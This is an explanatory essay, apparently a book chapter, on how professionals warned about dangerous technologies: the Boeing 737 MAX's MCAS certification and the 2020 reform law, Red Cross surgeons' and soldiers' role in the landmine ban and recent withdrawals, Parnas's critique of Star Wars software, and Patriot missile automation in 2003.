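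Nobody outside Boeing was well placed to insist on such a test. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to the company. In an internal survey that year, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Airline pilots couldn't object to MCAS because almost none of them had heard of it. In 2014 Boeing had described an early, weaker version in a presentation to Southwest Airlines, but the information did not reach the airline's pilots.

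The reforms that followed the Nagoya crash did not fully apply to the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA normally judges a design by the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for certification, and Boeing applied in January 2012. The new rule on crew error took effect in July 2013, about eighteen months too late to cover the MAX. The revised rule on cockpit warnings was already in force, but the FAA excused the MAX from parts of it after Boeing argued that a modern alerting system would be impractical and expensive. That system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both MAX crashes.

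### Between the two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log after landing but didn't mention the switches. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

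Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. The directive was binding, but it relied on pilots following the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Neither document named MCAS, although the FAA had included it in a draft and then deleted it. Boeing named the system in a message to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

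On 27 November, Boeing executives met leaders of the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots. CBS News and The Dallas Morning News later reported on a recording of the meeting. The pilots were angry that Boeing had not told them about MCAS, and they pressed the company to support a faster, more forceful response. A Boeing vice-president replied that he did not know whether understanding the system would have changed the outcome for Lion Air. The executives said a software fix might be ready in about six weeks but that they did not want to rush it.

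A crash had now shown that a crew could fail to stop MCAS, which gave the pilots the kind of evidence the engineers had lacked in 2016. The pilots could ask Boeing for a remedy but had no power to require one. American's pilots kept flying the MAX while they waited.

In December the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Officials may have reasoned that the risk was spread over decades, that a fix was only months away, and that an emergency directive would protect passengers until then. But that reasoning depended on the same assumption about pilots that had failed over the Java Sea. A year later, the FAA's head of aviation safety told the House committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the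 estimate.

The second crash came on 10 March 2019. A sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after take-off, and MCAS activated four times. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew used the cutout switches, but they could not move the stabiliser by hand and later restored the electric power. All 157 people on board died. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March.

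Boeing and the FAA had both heavily emphasized the pilots' mistakes. That June, Dan Carey, the president of the Allied Pilots Association, told Congress it was presumptuous to claim that US-trained crews would have avoided the crashes. The 2012 simulator result supports him, because the person who took more than ten seconds was a Boeing test pilot.

### What the 2020 law changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required the FAA to write rules under which a manufacturer that significantly changes an existing airliner must assess the effects of failures using realistic pilot response times. The manufacturer must update that assessment whenever it changes the design again. Boeing had not updated its assessment when it changed MCAS in 2016. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can alter the aircraft's flight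 path or airspeed without a command from the crew.

The Act kept delegation but limited it. The FAA may not delegate the approval of a critical design feature until it has itself checked the assumptions about human behaviour behind the design. It must also approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and the company may not interfere with those employees' work or stop them from talking to FAA staff.

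Congress also extended the whistleblower protection that already covered airline workers to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. A worker punished for reporting a safety violation can seek reinstatement and back pay. This might help someone like Ed Pierson, a supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory, who warned his general manager in June 2018 that pressure to build aircraft faster was endangering safety. His complaint was not about MCAS, however. The engineers who did ask about MCAS mostly accepted the answers they got, and legal protection does little for people who think their concern has been settled. The duty to disclose automated systems and the FAA's own check on assumptions probably matter more in their case.

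Pilots and researchers had asked for certification to account for realistic human behaviour long before the MAX, and the Act contains much of what they wanted. Carey and other pilots also gave evidence to Congress during its investigation. But after two crashes that killed 346 people, Congress would almost certainly have passed some reform even without the pilots and researchers. Their earlier warnings probably influenced what the law required more than whether Congress passed one.

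The Act has taken years to carry out. In April 2024 the FAA ordered major aircraft manufacturers to adopt formal systems for finding and managing safety risks, with a transition period that runs into 2027. That August it issued new rules on safety assessments for airliners. The Act would also have stopped the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022, but Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX. Congress lifted the deadline that month, on condition that the MAX fleet receive other safety improvements, including an additional source of angle-of-attack data.

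The Act also created an expert panel to review how manufacturers use their delegated powers. The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised the unit of employees who act for the FAA, and the panel found that this gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with them, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first.

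## How did surgeons and soldiers help to ban landmines, and why are states leaving the ban?

Surgeons working for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in the 1980s had more evidence than the Boeing engineers who raised questions about MCAS in 2016, who could point to little more than one slow reaction in a simulator. The surgeons' wards were full of patients who had lost a foot or a leg to an antipersonnel mine. Nobody doubted that mines injure people, but the surgeons had to persuade governments that the injuries were worse than war could justify. On that question, governments usually listened to soldiers.

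### What the surgeons counted

In 1986 Jacques Stroun, a Red Cross doctor in El Salvador, went to evacuate a 15-year-old girl whose leg a mine had torn apart. His team needed three days to get permission to reach her. In *Intervention by ICRC*, a speech he gave 25 years later, Stroun recalled that hundreds of his colleagues were seeing similar cases.

Coupland and Korver (1991), in *Injuries from antipersonnel mines*, turned such cases into figures. They reviewed a year's records from each of two Red Cross hospitals, covering 757 patients. The organisation's neutrality prevented them from naming the places, but Stroun later said that the research covered hospitals on the Thai-Cambodian and Afghan-Pakistani borders. They sorted the patients by how the mine had hurt them:

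| What happened | Patients | Average number of operations | Patients who needed blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stood on a buried mine | 201 | 4.6 | 151 |
| Hit by fragments from a mine that went off nearby | 369 | 2.5 | 51 |
| Was handling the mine | 41 | 3.0 | 5 |

The other records were too vague to classify. A buried mine drives earth, grass and the remains of the foot up into the body, so the other leg is often badly injured too. The 201 patients who had stepped on a mine lost all or part of 210 lower limbs. People who handled mines, including children who had picked one up, lost hands and sometimes their sight.

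Coupland and Korver counted women, boys under 16 and men over 50 as non-combatants. By that measure, non-combatants made up 30% of the mine patients at one hospital and less than 15% at the other. The definition is crude, since it counts a 30-year-old male farmer as a fighter and a 55-year-old fighter as a civilian. But Red Cross hospitals don't ask patients whether they are soldiers, to avoid accusations of gathering military information.

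Only six of the 757 patients died in hospital, but most had taken more than six hours to arrive, and Coupland and Korver concluded that the most seriously injured never reached hospital. The records could therefore show in detail what mines did to the people who reached a surgeon, but not how many people mines killed.

The ICRC then began to collect the same information routinely, and staff at five hospitals filled in a form for every war-wounded patient. *Victims of Antipersonnel Mines* (Coupland and Russbach, 1994) reports on 3,264 people injured by antipersonnel mines. Surgeons had amputated one leg in 39% of them and both legs in another 3%. About a third were non-combatants by the same rough definition.

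The database also covered other weapons, so it allowed a comparison that a mine ward alone could not. Coupland (1996), in *The Effect of Weapons*, published these averages for survivors who had reached a hospital within a day:

| Cause of injury | Days in hospital | Operations | Share who needed blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments from shells, bombs and grenades | 13.7 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Bullets | 18.1 | 2.1 | 16% |
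| All mines | 21.5 | 2.8 | 33% |
| Mines, where the patient lost a leg | 32.3 | 4.0 | 75% |

The last row is a slightly unfair comparison because it compares the worst mine injuries with bullet wounds of every severity. Coupland used it to represent people who had stepped on a buried mine, which is reasonable because such mines are designed to take off a foot. Even in the row for all mines, patients needed blood twice as often as people with bullet wounds.

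### From case records to a legal argument

Two old rules of war were relevant to landmines. One forbids weapons that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. The other forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and protects soldiers as well as civilians.

The hospital figures on women and children seemed to settle the first point, but armies blamed irregular forces that scattered mines without maps. They said that a disciplined army that fenced and recorded its minefields need not hurt any farmers. They therefore saw the casualties as evidence of misuse, not as a reason to ban the weapon.

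That answer doesn't work against the second rule, because that rule concerns what a weapon does to the person it was meant for. *Antipersonnel mines*, a 1997 article, argued that the campaign's focus on civilians had drawn attention away from soldiers. The law allows an army to put an enemy out of action, and a mine inflicts far more injury than that requires.

The argument depended on defining how much suffering is necessary. Coupland proposed treating the effects of bullets and shells as the accepted baseline and calling anything beyond it unnecessary. A weapon would fail if, for example, more than 10% of survivors had very large wounds, if survivors stayed in hospital for over a month on average, if more than 20% needed blood, or if it inevitably disabled them for life. Buried antipersonnel mines failed all four tests. But Coupland had chosen the limits after seeing the figures, and a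 critic could ask why he had picked 20% and not 40%. He admitted that supporters of a ban had been "unable to prove" that the mines broke the rule. He also recognized the counterargument that the mines' military usefulness justified the injuries.

By then, the records had already changed Red Cross policy. In *Mines* (1994), the ICRC stated that its surgeons had been reporting mine injuries as some of the worst they saw, and that its Medical Division had decided the problem needed a thorough study. In April 1993, the division brought 60 officers, diplomats, doctors, lawyers and mine clearers to Montreux, Switzerland. Mine manufacturers were invited but did not reply. Several participants wanted a total ban, while others preferred to start by banning mines that detectors could not find or that did not self-destruct.

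In February 1994 the ICRC endorsed a total ban. Its president, Cornelio Sommaruga, explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Red Cross Opposes a Partial Ban on Land Mines* that "we were pushed by our delegates in the field", meaning the medical staff who were operating on mine victims "again and again and again". The ICRC is describing its own motives here, but the 1994 statement supports its account, and so does Stroun, who called the medical study a turning point.

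### Asking soldiers what mines were for

A month before that decision, the ICRC had asked a group of military experts about the use of mines. The experts unanimously defended mines as a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. Governments repeated this claim in negotiations, usually without evidence, and the ICRC could find no published study that tested it. It therefore commissioned one from Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had worked in combat engineering and weapons research and then advised the United Nations on mine clearance.

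The resulting study, the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940. Blagden found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Infantry had advanced through minefields and accepted the casualties, and border minefields had not stopped infiltrators. A minefield was useful only if soldiers were watching it and ready to fire, which was often impractical.

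Armies had also rarely used mines in the controlled way their own manuals required. According to Blagden's study, they had done so only when two disciplined professional armies were fighting a short international war on a fairly static front. The armies needed time to mark and monitor their minefields, and somebody had to have the money and the will to clear them afterwards.

Minefields also hurt the armies that laid them. The ICRC still cites the case of an 11-kilometre barrier minefield that Australian forces laid in Vietnam. According to Tollefsen and Evans, two ICRC weapons specialists, its mines killed 55 Australian soldiers and wounded about 250, roughly a tenth of all Australian casualties in that war.

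Officers from eight countries met in February 1996 and unanimously endorsed the conclusion that the humanitarian harm far outweighed the mines' limited military value. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed it, including General Sir Peter de la Billière, who had commanded British forces in the 1991 Gulf War.

The study has several limitations. The ICRC had already called for a ban when it commissioned the work, and Blagden had no access to classified material. The officers signed as individuals. Some were admirals, military lawyers or medical officers with no obvious expertise in minefields, and none came from the United States, Russia, China, South Korea or Finland. The main test was also demanding, because very few weapons decide a war by themselves. A platoon commander may care only whether a minefield delays an attack by ten minutes.

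At a seminar in Manila in July 1997, Asian military analysts agreed with most of Blagden's conclusions, but several said that both sides had met the conditions for responsible use of landmines in the wars between India and Pakistan.

The study nevertheless had one strength, because armies had claimed for decades that antipersonnel mines were indispensable and nobody had produced the evidence. The ICRC asked for case studies that would contradict its findings. In 2004, ten serving and retired officers from eight countries reviewed the study in a personal capacity. They wrote in their report, which the ICRC published, that they still knew of no persuasive new case for the mines' military value.

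### American generals on both sides

On 3 April 1996, fifteen retired American commanders published an open letter to President Clinton in the New York Times. They called a landmine ban "not only humane, but also militarily responsible", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *In Its Own Words* (1997). The signatories included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the Gulf War coalition, David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and James Hollingsworth, a former commander of US troops in Korea. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, one of the main groups campaigning for a ban, paid for the page.

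Human Rights Watch supported them with the US Army's own records. Mines and booby traps caused a third of American casualties in Vietnam, and the Army estimated that 90% of these devices were American or contained American parts. The figures don't separate mines from booby traps, so they can't show how many soldiers a ban on mines would have saved. They do suggest that an army that stocks mines can expect some of them to be used against its own soldiers.

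Serving commanders disagreed, as did many retired ones. In July 1997 the chairman and vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, all the service chiefs and nine regional and functional commanders wrote to the Senate to oppose a bill against new deployments of antipersonnel mines. In *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land*, an article for the US military's press service, Kozaryn (1997) also reported a letter to Clinton from 24 retired four-star generals. They cited studies suggesting that American and allied casualties might rise by as much as 35% without self-destructing mines, though Kozaryn does not identify the studies.

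The commanders' case depended on a distinction between "dumb" and "smart" mines that the Red Cross rejected. The mines that maim farmers decades after a war are dumb mines, which stay live indefinitely. Smart mines destroy themselves after a set time, and if that fails, their batteries run out in about 90 days. The Pentagon had already destroyed 1.1 million dumb mines and planned to get rid of almost 2 million more. The commanders argued that taking away smart mines would endanger American soldiers without helping civilians.

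Later evidence weakened this argument. Tollefsen and Evans cite a 2002 US government review that found self-destructing mines failed much more often in the field than tests had predicted. Mine clearers have to treat every mine they find as live, even if its battery is probably dead. In the 2004 report published by the ICRC, the officers who reviewed Blagden's study also pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition troops had orders to avoid areas where their own side had scattered mines from the air.

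The commanders wanted to keep both kinds of mine in Korea, which had a short border with a million troops facing it. A Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that mines would slow an attack until other weapons could reach it (*Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*). This use of mines was more plausible than most of those Blagden had studied, because the front was static, professional soldiers watched it, and few civilians could wander in. Hollingsworth, who had commanded there, still thought the mines were unnecessary. Hank Emerson, another retired general, said they had done more harm than good in Korea, but he was remembering the fighting of the 1950s, when the front moved.

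Retired generals signed letters on both sides, so retirement alone can't explain the split. Much of the disagreement arose because the two sides were answering different questions. The Joint Chiefs asked whether American troops would be safer with smart mines available. The ICRC's officers asked whether antipersonnel mines, as armies and militias everywhere actually use them, do more good than harm when civilians are counted too. A general can consistently answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Generals also have no special authority on the second question, because it involves weighing a soldier's life in Korea against a child's leg in Cambodia, which is not a military skill.

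### Failed talks and a treaty by another route

The obvious place to restrict mines was the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states have more recently debated autonomous weapons. One of its protocols regulated how armies could use mines but did not ban their production or export. The protocol also applied mainly to wars between states, while most victims lived in countries with civil wars. States met to review the convention in Vienna in September and October 1995, then in Geneva in January and April 1996.

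Governments negotiated by consensus, so a determined few could block a ban. Blagden says governments typically argued that the mines they owned or made should remain legal. *Toward a global ban on landmines* (1995) reports that Cyrus Vance, who led the US delegation to a separate UN meeting on mine clearance in July 1995, called an outright ban "impossible" because most countries did not want one.

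Blagden's study and the retired commanders' letter both appeared shortly before the last session, and nearly half of the 51 participating states came to support a total ban, but the outcome was still weak. Sandoz, the ICRC's director of law, described it as minimal in a newspaper article, *Comment*. After 11 or 12 years, all antipersonnel mines would have to be detectable, and those scattered outside marked minefields would have to destroy themselves within thirty days.

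According to a United Nations record of the talks, the ICRC's representative had urged states to consider acting on their own if they could not agree. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, took a similar approach, inviting governments to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. States that objected could stay away, so the others did not have to wait for them. Sommaruga (1997), in *International Conference for the Total Prohibition of Anti-personnel Mines*, recalled that he was there and immediately offered the ICRC's support.

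The United States preferred to negotiate in the UN's Conference on Disarmament, but after six months the conference had not put mines on its agenda. In August 1997 the United States joined the Ottawa process, and it went to the final negotiations in Oslo with five demands. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, these were an exception for Korea, a waiver for American systems that mix antipersonnel and anti-tank mines, an optional nine-year delay, a right to opt out, and a right to sign with reservations. The other governments rejected the package.

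Clinton then refused to sign. Time's *no clean sweep for mines* reported that he had pressed the Pentagon hard to accept the treaty but would not compromise on the safety of American troops. A retired general told the magazine that Clinton "couldn't take on the Chiefs". Time added that the Senate would never have ratified the treaty over the Chiefs' objections.

The commanders' warning was therefore decisive in the United States, though Clinton also made concessions to supporters of a ban. He told the Pentagon to develop alternatives to smart mines by 2003 and to have them ready for Korea by 2006 (Clinton, 1997, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). He also appointed David Jones, who had signed the letter in favour of a ban, to advise on the work.

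Governments adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997, and it came into force in March 1999. It forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their land within ten. The treaty also calls for aid to survivors. Anti-tank mines remain legal.

### How much credit the professionals deserve

The surgeons gave their warning well before the treaty, which contains what the ICRC asked for and makes no exceptions for smart mines. A later medical paper, *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*, calls the descriptions by the surgeons Coupland and Korver "an important basis" of the campaign.

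Other groups also campaigned against mines, some of them earlier. Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights published a report on mines in Cambodia in 1991, and in the early 1990s the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, Human Rights Watch and Handicap International built a coordinated campaign. When the ICRC called for a ban in 1994 it was, in Stroun's words, "joining a worldwide movement". Campaigners also helped the soldiers reach much of their audience by paying for their letter and finding the Army's records.

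Survivors influenced politicians more than hospital statistics did. Time reported that Princess Diana's visits to young mine victims in Bosnia and Angola had moved Clinton and his wife, and that after her death the treaty became a kind of memorial to her. The ICRC launched its own media campaign in 1995 with the message that landmines must be stopped.

Publicity for the ban also spread some unreliable figures. Campaigners and officials often said that more than 100 million mines lay buried around the world. Giannou (1997), in *Antipersonnel landmines*, called this a fiction because nobody knew how many there were. He put the claim that most victims were civilians in the same category. Giannou was the medical coordinator of the ICRC's own campaign, and he published this a few days before governments signed the treaty. The surgeons' case did not depend on either claim, because their records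 showed that a large minority of patients were civilians, and the wounds were just as severe however many mines there were.

Canada and its allies did the most to determine when landmines were banned. In May 1996 negotiators already had the hospital data, Blagden's study and the American letter, but they agreed only to minimal restrictions. Sixteen months later, with much the same evidence, a different group of governments adopted a total ban because no objector could stop them. Without the surgeons, campaigners might still have won some kind of treaty, since other doctors and human rights groups were gathering similar evidence, but they would have found it harder to answer the claim that ordinary wounds of war were no reason to ban a weapon. The soldiers had a narrower role, giving ministers professional backing to overrule their own defence departments. That backing was not enough in the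 United States, where the serving chiefs were united in opposition.

### The countries next to Russia

In 1995 The Christian Science Monitor asked Sommaruga what he would say to an army officer in Finland, where mines were part of the national defence. He replied that there were other ways to defend a country, including anti-tank mines. Finland joined the treaty in 2012. It has now left, along with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, in the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. All five withdrawals have taken effect, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026).

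The advice to leave came from defence ministries and, in Finland, from the chief of defence. In late 2024 General Janne Jaakkola, who held that post, called for a debate on bringing the mines back because Russia was attacking in Ukraine with large numbers of infantry. In March 2025 the defence ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. They said the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces should be free to choose their weapons. Two weeks later, Finland's government announced its own plan to leave.

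Ukraine acted differently because it was already at war. Under the treaty, a state that is fighting when its withdrawal would take effect has to wait until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty has no procedure for suspension. It argued that the treaty bound only the defender, because Russia never joined and has mined Ukrainian land on an enormous scale. Two retired Ukrainian officers had been in the group of ten that reviewed Blagden's study in 2004 and compared antipersonnel mines to the sword, the pike and the horse.

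The mines cause the same injuries as before, and none of these governments has refuted the surgeons. But their planners now expect a different kind of war. The treaty's negotiators were mainly thinking of Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan, where armed groups scattered mines in other people's fields. The states on Russia's border expect to defend their own territory against a large army, and they would have maps, engineers and a strong interest in clearing the land afterwards. This is closer to Blagden's conditions for responsible use than almost any conflict he reviewed. It fails one of them, that the war be short, because the war in Ukraine has lasted for years.

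The ministers show that the danger is real but, like the armies in 1994, they don't show that antipersonnel mines would reduce it. A government might reasonably reply that it can't wait for a controlled study before an invasion, and that even a weapon that helps only a little is worth having when the country's survival is at stake.

Tollefsen and Evans, answering for the ICRC, wrote that drones, sensors and precise artillery can now watch an area and block movement through it and, unlike buried mines, can shift when the front does. Modern clearing equipment also gets through minefields faster. On some borders, marshes and floods can move mines or disable them, and the wet ground already slows attackers. They also cited Russian and Norwegian analyses of the first 1,000 days of the war in Ukraine, which gave no significant evidence that antipersonnel mines had brought a measurable advantage.

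The last point is weaker than it sounds. As Tollefsen and Evans acknowledge, reports from Ukraine rarely separate antipersonnel mines from anti-vehicle mines, so the same analyses could easily have missed a real benefit. Their price comparison doesn't help much either, because it sets an artillery shell full of scatterable mines, at about $13,500 in today's money, against a $2,000 surveillance system that does a different job. The argument about drones is better, because armies in Ukraine now rely on them so heavily. Tollefsen and Evans ask governments to assess rigorously and openly what the mines would add, which is a fair request of states that have just reclaimed the right to use them.

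### The count for 2025

The campaign's annual *Landmine Monitor*, published on 24 November 2026, recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded munitions in 2025, 10% more than the year before and the most since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives at least 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured. About 84% of the casualties were civilians, and half of those civilians were children, according to The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The surgeons recorded a much smaller civilian share, but the Red Cross hospitals were treating people from active wars and could only guess from age and sex who was a civilian.

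The withdrawals did not cause this increase. Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines in the civil war, had 1,891 casualties, the most of any country. Syria had 1,602, over 50% more than in 2024, as families returned after the fall of the Assad government to land that still held mines and shells. Neither country belongs to the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines, and new use is plainly a large part of the problem in Myanmar.

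The longer trend is more encouraging. In the early years of its campaign, the ICRC estimated that mines killed or wounded about 24,000 people a year. That estimate was rough, and the modern count of recorded cases certainly misses some, so the true fall may be smaller than the difference between the two figures. Members have also destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to the ICRC. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined the treaty, which now has 162 members.

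## Have engineers and soldiers obtained limits on automated weapons?

On 28 June 1985 David Parnas, a computer science professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned from a Pentagon panel on the computers for a planned defence against nuclear missiles. Unlike the Red Cross surgeons, who could count their patients, he was warning about a weapon that nobody had built. The Pentagon had offered him and eight other scientists $1,000 a day for their advice, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985).

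President Reagan had announced the planned defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", in March 1983, aiming to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Parnas did not object to weapons work in general, and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. He explained his resignation in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

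### Software that nobody could test

Parnas started from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If a bridge holds a ten-tonne lorry and a twelve-tonne lorry, it will almost certainly hold an eleven-tonne one, because a small change in the load makes only a small change in the strain. An engineer can therefore infer all the cases in between from a few tests. But a program can handle thousands of inputs correctly and fail on the next, as the Therac-25's did, and large programs have far too many possible states to test them all.

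Military software became reliable through use and repair. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to correct it, and left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

A missile defence would get no such period of repair. Its designers would have to write the software without knowing how enemy warheads and decoys would behave, or which of their own computers, sensors and weapons would still be working. The enemy could change its warheads and decoys on the day of the attack. The designers could not rehearse a nuclear war, and a real one would end before anybody could correct a fault. Parnas concluded that the country would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded", though he did not predict that the software would certainly fail.

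Some of his colleagues thought he had given up too quickly on a system that was still only a concept, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. The panel continued as the Eastport Study Group and judged in *Summer Study 1985* that engineers could develop the necessary technology within several years.

The group agreed with Parnas that a full-scale test was impossible short of war. It also criticised the contractors whose designs it saw for choosing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as something to add cheaply afterwards. It proposed changing the design so that engineers could learn about the whole system by testing its parts.

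The group compared the defence with America's own nuclear missiles, which nobody has ever fired all at once. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, and one missile's failure doesn't cause another's, planners can expect about 80% of the force to work in a war. They might trust a defence in the same way if it consisted of groups of weapons that hardly depended on one another. Close coordination, which would stop two weapons from firing at the same warhead, improved performance by only about 20%, so the group was willing to give up much of it. Engineers could then test small parts of the system, simulate huge numbers of battles on fast computers, and keep testing the system with simulated attacks once it was in orbit.

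This proposal would have made the software simpler, but the comparison with missiles has a weakness. A faulty valve in one missile doesn't make the next one fail, whereas every group of weapons that runs the same program has the same errors. If the program mistook a new kind of decoy for a warhead, all the groups might do so at once. In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz replied for the Eastport group that Parnas was responding to his own concerns and not to their report. But his concern that an enemy might do something unexpected also applied to their design.

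### Congress asks for another opinion

In December 1985 Parnas told a congressional committee that the country could not trust the software, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. Later that month Congress passed a spending law that ordered its Office of Technology Assessment to study the programme, and the accompanying report asked for an analysis of the software. The office put both Parnas and Seitz on its advisory panel.

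The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) largely supported Parnas. It found a significant probability that the system would "suffer a catastrophic failure", meaning a loss of at least 90% of its performance, the first time anyone used it in a real war. This was a judgement, since nobody could calculate the probability. Other large systems, such as the long-distance telephone network, had become dependable only after years of use and modification. *Disciplining Technopolitics*, a history of the debate, contrasts the physicists, who analysed idealised systems, with the computer experts, who appealed to common sense.

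Programme officials replied that adequate testing would be possible, and that the military had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence without testing them completely. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also rejected the finding. But the programme's own *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative* found a gap between the testing the system would need and what technology was likely to offer.

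The officials had a better argument available, because their plans had become much less ambitious. The first phase would stop a modest fraction of Soviet warheads at most, and was meant to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. Even an unreliable defence could do that, since the planners would have to allow for the chance that it worked. Parnas's argument was strongest against Reagan's original promise, because a country that gives up its other protection for a missile shield needs to know that the shield will work.

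By 1993 the programme had cost $30.4 billion, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993). Congress had given it on average 29% less than it requested, starting before Parnas resigned. In 1991 President Bush redirected the programme towards defending against small missile attacks. The Roanoke Times reported that in May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin declared "the end of the Star Wars era", explaining that the threat of a massive Soviet attack had ended. An official Army account, Lang (2018) in *SMDC History*, also credits the Soviet collapse.

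Tight budgets and the end of the Cold War explain the change much better than doubts about software do. Parnas probably helped bring about the study Congress ordered, and he gave critics an argument that officials had to answer, but he did not obtain a limit on the weapon. Nobody built the full system, so it remains unknown whether its software would have worked.

### Patriot's automatic mode

Some missile-defence logic did come to be used on the battlefield. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) recalled in *Patriot Wars* that one of the contractor's engineers told him they had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence.

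John Hawley, an air defence officer who became an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In his view, the automatic logic suited Safeguard, which was designed to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower, more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. Early studies he took part in suggested that the automatic mode was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

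The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's attitude. Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to manage each interception, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home proud of the system. In 1992 Hawley warned Patriot's developers and trainers to be careful with the automatic mode. He also wrote a paper applying existing research on automation to air defence. He says he "got nowhere", and the Army went on to reduce its crews' experience and training.

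### Two aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a US Navy F/A-18 and a British Tornado, which the system misclassified as a missile that homes in on radar. Three aircrew died.

The second of these incidents happened despite a new human check, which commanders had added after the first:

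1. Commanders left Patriot units in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired.
2. Radar interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as an incoming ballistic missile.
3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the units to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that they were in automatic mode.
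4. The first available launcher fired.
5. The interceptor's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile that did not exist, and homed in on the F/A-18.

This was mode confusion, the same kind of error that had contributed to the airliner crash at Nagoya nine years earlier. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

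Operators had seen signs of trouble. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, gave a second-hand account of crews wondering whether the targets on their screens were real. Some of the supposed missiles did not exist and others were American aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said tests had revealed problems in telling friend from foe since the early 1990s.

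The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the campaign, more than 4,000 for each missile that Patriot engaged. With some 60 Patriot units operating, the system had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could be deadly. The board said the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had ever found the money and determination to fix it.

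### What supervision demands of people

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at this. He described the same complacency and loss of skill that airline instructors had noticed in pilots. When something odd happens, an operator first has to work out what is going on. Hawley therefore considered an automated weapon with a badly trained crew fully automated in practice.

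In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traced the problem to well before the war. He described a culture of "trusting the system without question" and training that rewarded crews for mastering routine drills. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether anyone could do it.

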